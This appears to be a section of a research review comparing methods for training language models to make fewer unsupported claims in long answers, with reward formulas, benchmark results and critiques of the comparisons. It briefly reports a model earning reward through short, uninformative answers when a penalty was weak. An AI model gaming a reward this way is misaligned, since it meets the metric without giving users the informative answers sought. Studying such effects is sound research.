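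### Rewarding answers that evidence does not contradict

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses a simpler reward. A judge model compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages and gives one point if it finds no contradiction and zero otherwise. The reward therefore does not penalize a true but obscure claim that the pages do not mention.

This reward is also all-or-nothing, but it did not make Qwen3-8B drop supported facts. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6). The evaluation was stricter than the training reward because it required evidence to support each claim, so the model had not simply learned to satisfy the judge.

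A penalty for moving too far from the original model helped to prevent short, uninformative answers, which the model used to earn rewards when the penalty was weaker. The trained model often declined to answer PopQA questions. When the researchers told it to guess, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had become more cautious without losing knowledge.

Its average score on ten tests of other abilities also held steady, at 62.2 compared with 61.6. But the researchers stopped training if any of these scores fell by more than 10%, so the result does not show that longer training would be harmless.

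Other methods reward factual accuracy during the reasoning. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes FSPO, which rewards individual reasoning steps for accuracy. *FARCA* (2026) tries to assign credit more precisely to the parts of the reasoning that contain true or false claims. On two 3-billion-parameter models, it scored about two points higher on average than the strongest earlier factuality method and preserved the models' mathematical ability.

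### Rewarding the facts an answer needs

Counting supported claims does not show whether an answer includes the important ones. Wang and colleagues therefore had two models list required and optional points for each training question, and a third merge the lists. Their best-balanced reward is

$$R = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,J,$$

where $G$ is 1 if no sentence lacks support and $C$ measures coverage of the listed points. Optional points count only after the answer has covered all the required ones.

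Rewarding coverage alone made Qwen3-4B write 36.0 claims per answer instead of 16.0, and the share of fully supported answers fell from 21.4% to 9.7%. Rewarding support alone raised that share from 21.4% to 41.2% but lowered coverage from 45.9% to 33.4%. Rewarding both improved both measures, raising the share of fully supported answers to 27.3% and coverage to 49.9%.

The combined reward can still favour a cautious answer. A fully supported answer that covers one of five required points scores 0.56 before the judge's preference is counted. An answer that covers all five but contains one unsupported sentence scores 0.32 if there are no optional points to cover. The balance in the experiment may therefore depend on how often the model can write a fully supported answer.

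Half of the training prompts and some of the tests included documents, so these results mix faithfulness to those documents with factual recall. When the models wrote biographies from memory, almost none of their answers were fully supported, whichever reward was used in training. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited knowledge, which this training does not expand.

### Attaching a confidence to each claim

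A model could decide more carefully what to include if it knew which of its claims were doubtful. CURE, the method in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trains a model to think, list its claims and give each one a confidence between 0 and 1. Training has three stages:

1. Fine-tuning and a first round of reinforcement learning teach the format and keep the claims relevant and checkable.
2. DPO trains the confidence scores. Each pair contains the same claims, but another model has corrected the confidence levels in the preferred version.
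3. A second round of reinforcement learning rewards correct claims, without adjusting the text that expresses confidence.

In the last stage, an answer with $N$ claims receives

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - \epsilon),$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and $\epsilon$ is 0.6 in the main experiments. A claim with probability $p$ of being correct changes the expected reward by $p - 0.6$, so the model gains only from claims with more than a 60% chance of being right. When the model is in use, a separate threshold can remove low-confidence claims before it writes the final answer.

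For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, precision rose from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies and from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact. Most of the gain on biographies came during the confidence stage, when precision rose from 49.2% to 64.7%, even though both responses in each training pair made the same claims. The model may have learned to leave out claims it would otherwise have had to mark as doubtful.

CURE's confidence scores are only moderately informative. On FactBench, a set of difficult prompts from real chats, a correct claim received a higher score than an incorrect one 66.7% of the time, compared with 54.1% for the original model's token probabilities and 50% for chance. On biographies, CURE's scores were slightly less accurate than the token probabilities, at 67.6% compared with 69.1%.

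Training accuracy and confidence together worked less well. About 95% of the confidence scores exceeded 0.9, because correct claims became more common during training and high confidence was usually rewarded.

The paper also reports that CURE's precision on biographies is 39.9% higher, in relative terms, than that of Chen and colleagues' model. This comparison is unfair because it uses their published scores, and the same Llama model, before either method was applied, scored 25.9% in their study and 45.7% in this one. Precision on biographies rose by almost the same amount from each study's own starting score, by 21.2 percentage points with the earlier method and 20.2 with CURE.

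### Separating exploration from the final answer

*Only Say What You Know* trains a model to leave doubtful facts out of its answer while still letting it consider them in its thinking. The researchers collect a model's thinking and answers, then use VeriScore to label each step of the thinking as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 rewrites the answer to remove or soften anything that depends on an unreliable step. The model then learns to produce the labelled thinking and the revised answer. Smaller models can receive further training from a larger one.

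This method, calibration-aware generation, raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 60.2% to 70.8% across five sets of prompts, before any training from a larger model. Recall fell from 79.4% to 73.1%. The reliability labels seem to matter. On biographies, the full method raised Qwen3-14B's F1 score from 43.5 to 54.7, but the method without the labels raised it only to 48.1.

The recall figures probably understate how much the model leaves out, because recall doesn't count supported claims beyond the target number. A model can drop those claims without lowering its recall. In a test of efficiency, Qwen3-8B's final answers became 63% shorter.

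On biographies, looking up documents helped far more than the training did. Retrieval alone raised Qwen3-8B's F1 score from 39.9 to 84.4, while the training alone raised it to 49.7. On FAVA, each added only about two points.

### How the methods compare

The table shows one main result for each method. An empty cell means that the main results give no figure.

| Method | Starting model and test | Precision | Coverage | Refusals | Other abilities |
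|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and relevance reward | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, six prompt sets | 45.0% → 68.1% | Supported claims: 23.5 → 29.0 | | Answers preferred 54.4% of the time |
| No-contradiction reward | Qwen3-8B, Biography | 23.8% → 54.2% | Supported claims: 8.8 → 8.6 | 55.2% on PopQA | Ten-test average: 61.6 → 62.2 |
| Support, key points and relevance | Qwen3-4B, four prompt sets | Fully supported answers: 21.4% → 27.3% | Key points: 45.9% → 49.9% | | Creative writing win rate: 20.8% → 29.2% |
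| CURE | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Biography | 45.7% → 65.9% | Recall close to original model on FactRBench | | |
| Calibration-aware generation | Qwen3-8B, five prompt sets | 60.2% → 70.8% | Recall: 79.4% → 73.1% | | Better on PopQA and GPQA |

The methods in this table cannot be ranked against each other because the studies used different tests and judges. *Only Say What You Know* also reran the first two methods, and its results raise doubts about them. On five models, neither reward changed average precision by more than 2.5 points. For Qwen3-8B's biographies, the no-contradiction reward lowered precision from 30.7% to 29.6%, whereas the original study reported a 30-point gain with the same model and the same kind of prompt.

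The reruns may have used different training prompts or a weaker setting for some part of the reward, and researchers often tune a competing method less carefully than their own. But if small changes in the setup can remove the whole gain, developers cannot rely on the published figures. An independent team would need to apply all five methods to the same model and score the resulting models with the same judge.

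All five methods started from models that had already been post-trained, so they show what an additional factual stage can do. None of the studies combined a factual reward with the usual rewards in a full post-training recipe, or followed the factual stage with ordinary training. The usual rewards could easily counteract a factual one. When *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* rewarded Qwen3-8B for a judge's rating of overall quality, the share of unsupported claims in the model's long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. OLMo 3's reinforcement learning includes a similar reward for chat.

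The accuracy tests of these methods also use single requests. HalluHard covers three turns, but its results on reasoning effort are averages over all three, so they do not show whether reasoning slows the decline. A model that leaves out doubtful claims would put fewer errors into the conversation, which should help with later questions. But users may ask for the details it left out. Chen and colleagues have released their training code and data, so other researchers could reproduce their model and test it on such follow-up questions.
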